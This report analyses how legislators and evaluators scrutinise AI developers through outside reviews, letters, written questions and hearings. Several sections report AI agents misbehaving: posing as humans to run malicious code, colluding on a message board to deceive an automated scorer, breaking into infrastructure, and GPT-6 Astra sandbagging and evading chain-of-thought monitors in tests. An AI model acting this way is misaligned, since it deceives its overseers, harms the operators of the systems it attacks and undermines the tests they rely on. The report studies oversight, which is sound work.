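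MPs who rely on AISI also have to scrutinise its work. In August, AISI disclosed an incident in its own testing that involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval to run malicious code on a live website. Narayan told The Indian Express that the actions had failed and that AISI had quickly stopped them. MPs can pursue such an incident more easily than one inside a company, because AISI is part of the government they oversee.

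### METR and Redwood Research

Independent researchers got unusually deep access to OpenAI's records after the break-in at Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at the company's premises between 29 July and 16 August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, sets out the terms they worked under. Committees should read those terms as carefully as the findings, because they determined what the reviewers could discover.

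OpenAI gave the reviewers more than 70,000 messages and files, the contents of the main message board that the agents had set up in a software cache. It also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. The reviewers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The reviewers' access improved as they worked. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and at first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers described the gaps in this data in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts (including some duplicates) chosen by a simpler search. The reviewers estimate that they received slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. This is a good sign for outside review, since their criticism led to better data.

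The review also corrected OpenAI's original account, which said the agents were after the answers to their test. The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The correction matters to legislators because test answers can be kept away from agents, but agents that work together to deceive their examiners cast doubt on other test results too.

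OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out several subjects that a committee would probably consider more important:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- how it had arisen in training
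- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the agents had got into the systems they attacked
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. This excluded the agents' earlier messages, which dated back to May, and the days between 13 and 19 July, when agents compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. The reviewers could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so their work is not confirmation of it.

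According to The Decoder, METR had recently argued that an independent investigator should be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. In this case METR could interview staff and read most of the records, but it had no access to the main model or the training data.

The reviewers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 over the six days. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The reviewers' private report included more than 100 extracts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published report, so the reviewers had to paraphrase some of the rest. They could describe the terms of the engagement, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the removals the report notes.

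METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with developers, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It concedes that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Even if its staff are honest, an evaluator that needs to be invited back can't be as independent as one with a legal right of access.

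The reviewers also lacked time to read everything. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the reviewers had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The reviewers caught several errors in the agents' work, expected that others remained, and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. They doubted they could have done the investigation in the time available without AI.

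On 9 September Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic US senator, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask whether the company had denied the reviewers any information. He also asked whether they had received data about nearly 20,000 posts that other researchers had since found on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating. METR's account supports the complaint that OpenAI restricted the period under review, but offers less support for the idea that the company was uncooperative, because it repeatedly supplied more data within that period.

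### How the checkers compare

| | GAO | AISI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for | Congress | The British government | Itself, on terms agreed with the developer |
| Can examine | Products that any customer can use | Unreleased models that developers choose to share | Internal records that a developer agrees to provide |
| Skill | Investigators who consult outside experts | Specialist testers | Specialist researchers, who relied heavily on AI for analysis |
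| Speed | Tests in spring, publication in November | Can test before release if it has the model | Four weeks from agreement to publication |

Only GAO works for a legislature, and only GAO could begin without a developer's consent. But it saw the least, because its investigators had no access to unreleased models or company records. METR and Redwood saw the most, though the company they were investigating helped decide what they would look at. At present, a committee can't get both independence and deep access from the same checker, so it needs to consult more than one.

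GAO's method suits claims about products on sale, such as a claim that a chatbot refuses to help with violence. It doesn't work for claims about models that a developer uses only internally, because only people inside the company or invited by it can check them. For those claims, a committee can ask the developer to accept an outside review and let the reviewers choose the dates and questions. If the developer refuses, members can ask it to explain publicly why.

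The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models, independent verification and a power to stop unsafe development. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, to hold such powers. It also heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. A regulator's right to enter a company would not automatically extend to a group like METR, so Parliament would have to decide whether outside evaluators should have that right as well.

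## What do lawmakers' letters and written questions achieve?

Any member of a legislature can write to an AI developer without permission, staff or a budget, though the company has no duty to reply. A letter from a committee chair carries more weight, because the chair can follow it with a hearing and, in some cases, a formal order to appear. British MPs and peers can also send a minister a written question. The minister normally answers within days, and Parliament publishes both the question and the answer. Ministers answer only for the government, so an MP can ask what officials know about Google's models but can't put a written question to Google. The US Congress has no equivalent to these written questions, so its members write letters.

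### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented British case began on 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card or any other information about its safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that Google had promised them on 2 April that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming", but had published neither a week later. Google also didn't tell them whether AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model, although it had given AISI earlier versions of Gemini.

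The six-page card that Google published on 16 April did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but didn't name them. It had published longer technical reports by the end of June, but according to PauseAI, none of them identified the testers or disclosed whether any government had taken part.

On 24 June an MP asked whether the science secretary would talk to Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied on 2 July, according to a copy of the exchange on Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks Parliament (*Google*, 2025). She said the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, AISI was in discussions with all the major developers, and ministers welcomed Google's latest safety framework. The same day, an MP asked what assessment ministers had made of Google's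 compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clark's answer of 7 July, also on Parallel Parliament, repeated her previous one word for word and did not mention the model.

The wording of the questions made this easy. An MP who asks about discussions will be told that discussions are taking place, and a minister asked for an assessment she has not made can describe her general policy instead. Neither MP asked whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March. AISI was part of Clark's department, so officials there knew the answer. Clark might have refused to give it on grounds of commercial confidentiality, but the refusal would have been on the record. The government can release this kind of information, since AISI's director told a committee chair in September 2026 that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

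PauseAI tried a different approach. Its volunteers emailed their MPs and asked them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. About 60 parliamentarians had signed when the group published it on 29 August 2025, and the copy on its website, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now has 63 names from more than ten parties. Only 14 are MPs. The others sit in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They signed as individuals, so the letter had no committee behind it. They asked Google to:

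- accept that a model is "deployed" once the public can use it
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models
- identify, for each release, the government agencies and other outsiders that tested it, and when they did so

Google responded the same day, through the press. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quoted its statement that its models undergo safety checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google had not given reporters this information in April, and it had no legal duty to provide it. But Google did not say whether AISI had tested the model before or after its release, did not name the other testers, and did not agree to any of the three requests.

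### Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

Google said in the same statement that it was keeping its Seoul commitments, but the signatories said it had failed to honour them. Parts of the commitments' text support each side.

The signatories have the better argument about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had been "deployed". Anyone could use it free of charge from 25 March, so calling it "experimental" shouldn't have changed Google's obligations. Even so, Google may not have been in breach, because the obligation was to test before deployment, which Google said it had done, and the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing the results.

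The signatories also quoted the promise of "public transparency" without its exception, which lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The exception could cover the details of a dangerous test, but it is hard to see how it could cover a whole model card. The companies' 2023 promise to the White House is a better basis for the complaint about lateness, although it doesn't require a report on the day of launch.

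The strongest complaint still concerns the promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part, which requires a company that involves nobody to say so. PauseAI reads the promise as applying to each release. Google could argue that it covers only "the process of assessing the risks of their AI models", which a company could describe once for all its models. The wording allows either reading. Even under Google's reading, a reference to unnamed "external testers" did not explain whether any government was involved, and governments are the first example the text gives. Google's statement in August also weakens any defence based on confidentiality, because it named AISI with no apparent harm to its business.

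Google has been more open since the letter. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said that AISI had had early access and named several private firms that had also assessed the model. The letter may have contributed, but other developers were already naming outside testers in their system cards, which gave Google another reason to do the same.

### System cards as nutrition labels

American senators took up the same subject in December 2025 without mentioning Gemini 2.5 Pro. Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and Katie Britt, a Republican, joined one more senator from each party in writing to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Luka, Character.AI and xAI. Their main concern was chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves. In the letter, which Schatz's office published in *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, they called system cards "the closest equivalent to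 nutrition labels for AI models". They objected that the cards had no common format and that companies could publish them after releasing the product, decide for themselves which releases were too minor to need one, and leave a card unchanged after learning something new about a model.

The senators asked the eight companies to commit to timely and consistent disclosure, and to long-term research on how chatbots affect users' wellbeing. Answers were due by 8 January 2026, but the companies' replies are not known. The list of faults is probably the most useful part of the letter, because later questioners can use it to judge all eight companies by the same standard. The senators also asked the companies to keep the promises they had made in Seoul and to the G7. In doing so, members of both parties publicly endorsed those promises.

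### The August letters on the break-ins

The Hugging Face incident led to many more letters. The earliest was bipartisan and asked for less than the others. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). A company may be franker in a briefing than in a letter it expects newspapers to report, but the public may never find out what it said.

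Ramirez also signed a much longer letter a week later, which 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui sent to OpenAI on 10 August. It contained 23 questions, with more than 30 sub-questions, set a deadline of 24 August, and asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the incident. The questions draw closely on OpenAI's own documents (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). For example, the members asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, "at what capability level, on what date, and by whom", and whether the safeguards required for that level had been in place before the test began.

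The members also noted that in February 2026 OpenAI had released a model it rated a high cybersecurity risk, but without some of the safeguards its framework prescribed. OpenAI's reason was that the model could not act independently over long periods. The members asked what OpenAI was doing to comply with its framework now that its models clearly could.

Twenty-two members of Congress sent Anthropic 17 questions about the three break-ins it had disclosed in July, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. One question drew on Anthropic's own research. The company had classified the break-ins as operational failures rather than alignment failures because the models had believed that the internet they were using was simulated. The evidence for that belief appeared to be the models' written reasoning, but Anthropic had also published a study showing that such reasoning often omits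 what drives a model's behaviour. The members asked whether it had checked the models' beliefs in any other way and, if not, why the written reasoning was good enough.

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline and OpenAI a week late, on 31 August. Neither published its logs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), OpenAI told the members it was working on procedures to shut systems down automatically. For much of the rest, it referred them to material already public, such as a conference presentation, a blog post and the review by METR and Redwood Research.

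On 2 September Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply "insufficient" and listed nine matters it had left open. These included how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without authorisation, the models' classification, and whether the company had informed law enforcement. Casar also objected that six days of supervised access for selected investigators was no substitute for publishing the logs.

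OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold the logs, since logs of a successful attack could include working exploits, passwords and other companies' data. Those reasons don't apply to a number, a date or a risk level. Because the members asked for the logs and these simpler facts together, OpenAI's fairly defensible refusal to share the logs distracted from its failure to provide the facts.

Casar also told Anthropic that it had failed to answer most of the questions in full. Its reply did give new information on the question about the models' beliefs, which was based on the company's own study. According to Casar's office, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had correctly recognised that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but had then convinced itself that they were not. The company also disclosed that it had run follow-up experiments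 to test the models' beliefs, but revealed little about the results.

By September the members could also use one company's disclosures to question another. OpenAI had admitted that one of its teams had noticed its agents' unauthorised messages in late May but did not report how serious they were. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there, or at Irregular, the outside firm that ran its tests, had seen unexpected network traffic before 23 July. OpenAI had postponed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, so he asked whether Anthropic would do the same. He gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full, and it isn't known whether they did.

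Everyone who signed the letters of 10 August belonged to the minority party. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*, they could not call a hearing or compel anyone to attend one, so they also wrote to the Republican Speaker of the House to ask for hearings.

### The September letters and the GPT-6 Astra system card

The next letter came from Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management. On 9 September he sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for records of how it handled rogue AI activity, with a deadline of 1 October. According to Reuters, he complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and called its decision to continue testing "reckless". Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that he also wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind the leadership's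 decisions.

Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI the same day, with seven questions and a deadline of 24 September. He asked about the limits on METR's review and about the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. His questions show that system cards are useful to lawmakers, and that quoting them loosely is dangerous.

OpenAI had released Astra six days earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its framework. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI lists the protections it added, including an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it, and monitoring for misbehaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools.

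According to the card, Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and Astra is better at controlling what it writes there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

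Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had released Astra, a model that it had "acknowledged" was both less monitorable and more prone to attempting to evade monitoring. The model's system card supports the first point, but the second goes further than the card does. OpenAI based its finding about evasion largely on tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI could therefore reply by correcting the senator, without explaining why it released the model. Blumenthal's footnote for the claim cites a post on X, not the card.

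He would also have had to check which version of the card he was quoting. OpenAI revised the card's section on alignment on the date of his letter, adding that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published at launch, says that Astra is better aligned than Sol without the limitations that now accompany that claim in the card. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected some of Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly.

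Blumenthal's question about OpenAI's governance was better because the company can't answer it by pointing to a technical report. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee that advises its board, and he asked which of the committee's recommendations, if any, the board or the company had rejected or failed to carry out.

Chris Van Hollen, another Democrat, wrote to OpenAI the next day and asked it to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson, responding to the senators, called the incident an important moment for AI safety and pointed to the detailed report OpenAI had already published. No direct reply to Hawley or Blumenthal appears to be public. Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September, the day before his deadline.

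### Writing to ministers and public bodies

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, instead of to OpenAI. In her letter of 4 September, the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the break-in at Hugging Face meant for Britain's approach to AI safety, what requirements there were to report such incidents, what ministers had discussed with developers, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The minister can answer all of these questions because they concern the government's own rules and opinions.

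Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, who had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. She asked what assessment the government had made of the conflict of interest before agreeing to this. A committee has every right to pursue such questions about the state's dealings with a developer, even if it can't question the developer.

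She asked for a reply by 18 September and promised to publish it. No reply appears to be public, but committees can be slow to publish. On 25 June, the Treasury Committee's chair wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, about advanced AI models. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026) shows that the agency replied on 16 July, but the committee did not publish the reply until 2 September.

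Public bodies can also be slow to cooperate. In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. He copied the letter to Narayan, the minister responsible for the institute. A chair who is unhappy with a developer has no equivalent minister to copy in. The director gave evidence to the committee on 13 October.

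### What the letters and questions produced

| Sent by and to | Deadline | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPs to British ministers, June and July 2025 | Set by parliamentary custom | Talks with Google and an assessment of its compliance | Identical answers after 8 and 5 days, with no assessment |
| About 60 UK parliamentarians to Google DeepMind, August 2025 | None | A definition of deployment, a timeline for reports, names of testers | Press statement the same day, naming AISI |
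| Schatz, Britt and two others to eight companies, December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | Timely, consistent safety disclosures | Not known |
| 29 House Democrats to OpenAI, August 2026 | 24 August | Logs and answers to 23 questions | Reply on 31 August, without logs; Casar listed nine gaps |
| 22 House Democrats to Anthropic, August 2026 | 24 August | Logs and answers to 17 questions | Reply on 24 August, without logs; most answers incomplete, according to Casar |
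| Onwurah to the UK AI minister, September 2026 | 18 September | The government's assessment and its view of voluntary commitments | No public reply |
| Blumenthal to OpenAI, September 2026 | 24 September | Answers to seven questions, including on Astra's release | Press statement; no public reply |
| Hawley to OpenAI, September 2026 | 1 October | Answers to 16 questions, and records | Press statement; no public reply |

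The number of questions seems to have made little difference. PauseAI's signatories made three requests and obtained one useful fact, while the House Democrats asked 40 questions and received two long but incomplete replies. The useful fact, from Google, came through a journalist, who may have done as much to obtain it as the 60 signatories.

### What makes a question hard to evade

A good question asks for a fact that the recipient must have. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* makes this point about Hawley's investigation. Because OpenAI had already published a detailed timeline of its failures, the useful questions left were ones it could hardly claim to be unable to answer: why it restarted its tests in July, who authorised the restart, and whom the staff who noticed the problem in May had told.

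The question should also avoid anything the recipient can dispute and should not ask for an impossible promise. House Democrats asked both companies to commit to measures that would "guarantee" no repeat of the incidents. No honest developer could promise that, so their silence was unsurprising. The table below suggests alternatives to three of the questions.

| What the lawmakers asked | How the recipient could avoid it | A harder question to avoid |
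|---|---|---|
| What assessment has the minister made of Google's compliance? | Restate the policy | Did AISI test Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March 2025? |
| Do you commit to guardrails that guarantee this won't happen again? | Say nothing, or promise to do better | Which tests have you stopped since July, and who can restart them? |
| Why did you release a model more prone to evading monitoring? | Dispute the description | Your card reports that Astra can underperform undetected when pushed to. Who decided that this was acceptable for release, and on what evidence? |

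Ministers can avoid broad policy questions just as easily. In April 2026 an MP asked Narayan about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. His answer, published on Parallel Parliament, included the government's general view that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use.

It also helps to ask few questions and number them, to announce in advance that the answers will be published, and to write again with a list of what is missing, as Casar did. None of this forces a developer to answer. OpenAI left open even a very precise question about how it had classified its models. The company clearly records such information, because it published Astra's risk level with the model on 3 September, the day after Casar complained about the gap. The question is therefore a good one to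 ask again when an executive appears in person.

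## What happens when developers are questioned at a hearing?

At a hearing, a company's representative has to answer on the spot and in public, and the questioner can ask again, whereas a company has weeks to word its reply to a letter. Between 30 September and 13 October 2026, lawmakers in Washington, New York and London held hearings on the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent representatives to New York and then, eight days later, to London, so readers can compare their answers.

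### How a hearing runs

A hearing usually starts with a letter from the committee's chair. On 22 September Liam Byrne invited the four companies to appear before the Commons business committee on 13 October, and gave them a week to accept. He also sent them ten questions, which, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), covered compulsory safety tests, AISI's access to models and training data, and the personal responsibility of executives who approve a model's release. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that Byrne wanted written answers before the hearing and told the companies that trust was the central issue in his committee's work on AI.

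The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) gives examples of what MPs might ask in person:

- Should companies decide for themselves whether a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or should the law require tests before release?
- Do companies accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, such as deceptive behaviour or a model copying itself without permission?
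- What stops competition between companies or countries from driving safety standards down, and which international requirements should be mandatory?

A company can answer all of these questions without disclosing anything about its own conduct, because they ask what the law should be. They are still worth asking, because ministers considering a law want to know which companies would resist it. The question about international rules also concerned a specific declaration. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reported that more than 20 countries supported a Finnish declaration calling for mandatory testing before release, and that Britain had not signed it.

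British MPs normally meet in private before a hearing to agree who will ask what. They question the witnesses in panels, with each MP taking a theme and pressing anyone who hasn't answered. Committees of the US Congress are more formal. Witnesses submit written testimony, read out a short opening statement and answer each member's questions for a fixed time, often five minutes. The time limit helps evasive witnesses, because a long answer uses up the member's time. Members can send further questions afterwards, and the committee prints the replies with the record of the hearing.

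The UK Parliament numbers every question in its published transcripts so that a later committee can cite a particular answer. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), published under the committee's earlier name, covers 43 questions (195 to 237) from an inquiry into AI and work, put to three ministers in one panel on 8 July. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2026) gives the transcript's publication date as 13 July, so outsiders could check the ministers' exact words within a week.

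Time is usually the main constraint at a hearing. The business committee set aside an hour for the four developers on 13 October. If each company had answered all ten of Byrne's questions aloud, it would have had 90 seconds per answer and no time for follow-up questions. When developers answer in writing beforehand, MPs can spend the hour asking about whatever the companies left out.

### Who the companies sent

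| Company | New York, 5 October | London, 13 October |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Logan Graham, head of the Frontier Red Team | Lord Booth-Smith, head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
| OpenAI | Morgan Dwyer, head of policy development and operations | Tom Duff Gordon, vice-president and head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
| Google | Alice Friend, director of AI and emerging technology policy | Owen Larter, senior director at Google DeepMind |
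| Meta | Shane Cahill, AI policy director for legislation | Rob Sherman, vice-president for global policy |

No company sent its chief executive to either city. Seven of the eight witnesses worked on policy, and the other was Graham, whose team tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities. One witness, Booth-Smith, sits in the House of Lords and so belongs to the Parliament that was questioning him.

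Policy staff are well placed to explain what law a company would accept. But they don't run the tests or approve releases, so they can truthfully say they don't know about either. In New York, Dwyer was asked about a report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. She replied that she had not been involved in the decision and didn't know whether that was the reason, according to Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. She added that OpenAI had strong internal policies against retaliation.

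A committee can avoid this by asking for the person who holds a particular role instead of letting the company choose. When Byrne asked about personal responsibility, for example, none of the witnesses in London had a job title that suggested they approved releases. The right witness from Anthropic would be the Responsible Scaling Officer, and from OpenAI perhaps a member of the Safety and Security Committee.

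### The British hearing

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee arranged its witnesses so that the companies would have to respond to their critics. Its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both former OpenAI researchers, as appearing at two o'clock with two other researchers, Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving. The four companies followed at three, and officials, including AISI's director, at four.

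Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. He told MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high" and that he had resigned because he no longer believed OpenAI would act responsibly (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He said that he had felt pressure "to mince my words a bit" in public and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler said that people at OpenAI had resisted describing its technology as "dangerous".

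The allegation about unpublished research is probably the most useful of these for readers of safety reports, because comparing one system card with the previous one won't reveal a forecast that a company decided not to publish. An MP could ask OpenAI how many such papers it has blocked since 2024 and who made the decisions. According to the Society for Computers & Law, former employees also described contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns. These would help explain why so few current employees testify.

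The evidence about OpenAI was fairly old, though. Adler left in late 2024 and acknowledged that the company's culture might have changed since. Kokotajlo left the same year, so neither could give an insider's account of how OpenAI handled the break-in at Hugging Face. Jacob Coxon had more recent inside experience, but at Anthropic. He had resigned that September, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Koopman (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, reported that Parliament had invited him to give evidence, but he was not among the witnesses on 13 October.

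The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the former employees' evidence to the companies immediately, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This was a good arrangement because MPs and the public could hear an allegation and the reply on the same afternoon, before a press office had time to prepare a statement. But the critics had no chance to correct the companies' replies. A committee could bring one critic back for the last ten minutes or invite written comments on the transcript.

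#### What the companies said about voluntary rules

The companies disagreed about whether voluntary promises were enough. Booth-Smith said rules should be mandatory. Duff Gordon was more cautious but wanted some binding elements, starting with incident reporting, and supported an international convention. He did not think relying on voluntary commitments for the most advanced models was a good long-term plan. When MPs asked Larter directly whether he supported a binding legal framework, he replied that Google DeepMind's priority was working on standards. Infobae reported that Sherman was glad Britain already had regulators for particular industries to build on.

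The answers from Anthropic and OpenAI were not very surprising. By the time Byrne sent the invitations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for tougher safeguards and OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed him. A binding rule would also constrain Anthropic's rivals, which its voluntary promises could not. MPs learned more from the answers Google DeepMind and Meta gave. Larter and Sherman did not reject a law outright, but when given the chance to support one, each talked about something else.

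Sherman's answer was also consistent with what he had told another committee. On 25 February he and Ginny Badanes of Microsoft appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Sherman called Britain's AI strategy "a really thoughtful and sensible approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, and both companies welcomed more consistent standards between countries. Such praise for existing arrangements can be sincere, but it is also a polite way of declining new ones. MPs could have asked him which existing regulator can stop the release of an unsafe general-purpose model. According to the evidence officials gave an hour later, AISI does not have that power.

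#### What the companies said about thresholds

The developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But each company has its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has met them, so these assurances don't all mean the same thing.

Duff Gordon offered GPT-6.1 Astra, the finished model that OpenAI had cancelled in September, as evidence that the company was "not racing to the bottom". He said the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The example is strong because OpenAI gave up a product when no law required it to. It also shows how much depends on the company, since outsiders don't know how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would have cancelled it over a smaller failure.

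Booth-Smith said, "For our deployed models, we think they are safe." His statement did not cover models Anthropic was using only internally. An MP who had read the August risk report could have asked whether he thought the unreleased Model 2 was safe too.

He was more forthcoming about misuse. He said the most immediate risk was in hacking, where Mythos was finding tens of thousands of security flaws a month, and he accepted that AI could do real harm by helping people make biological or chemical weapons. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, was giving his annual threat assessment nearby at the same time, and said biological weapons were the possible misuse of AI that concerned him most, although such misuse had not yet happened. Byrne later contrasted that warning with the officials' admission that Britain's system was voluntary.

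### The New York hearing

The New York City Council questioned the same four companies on 5 October while considering bills to protect whistleblowers and create a city-run "kill switch" for AI. The hearing was much longer than the British one, with 14 panels and dozens of speakers, and the companies' representatives testified under oath. Three of the companies agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, and SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena.

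#### The missing number

Julie Menin, the council's speaker, wanted each company to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. Dwyer answered, "I don't know", and added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those levels was "remotely acceptable".

If even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, OpenAI needs some reason to believe that its own work carries a smaller risk, and Dwyer had just said that she didn't know how large the risk was. She may have meant only that OpenAI would always try to reduce it. But a council member could fairly have asked how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release if it has no estimate of the risk.

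The other three answers appear in ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026). Cahill said that Meta's safety system had several layers and that he did not want to be imprecise. Friend said that Google had frameworks for detecting dangerous capabilities, but that the science was not rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks. Graham said that Anthropic had been working on quantifying risks for four years, that the process was intricate, and that the company published reports on how likely it thought certain threats were.

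Menin concluded that no company at the hearing could "quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening", and called the answers "troubling at best", according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). That was slightly unfair to Friend, because nobody has observed enough AI catastrophes to calculate a frequency, and an exact percentage would have been false precision. But a company could still have given her a range, or told her whether the risk had risen over the past year and why.

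Anthropic had in fact published something of this kind in September, when it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Graham could usefully follow up by asking what range of probabilities each phrase covers. If Anthropic has no range in mind, the phrases are less informative than they look.

Coxon, who testified in person, estimated that it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, which could end in extinction. He was also relying on judgement, so his estimate had no better scientific basis than one from the companies would have had. But the companies gave none, so his was the only probability that people at the hearing heard.

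#### Promises under oath

Menin also asked the companies to promise not to release a model that had failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. This question was harder to evade than the one about probability because it called for a decision. Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not release models that the company itself did not consider safe. She said that its evaluations involved third parties and the British and American governments, and that it had delayed releases before and would do so again.

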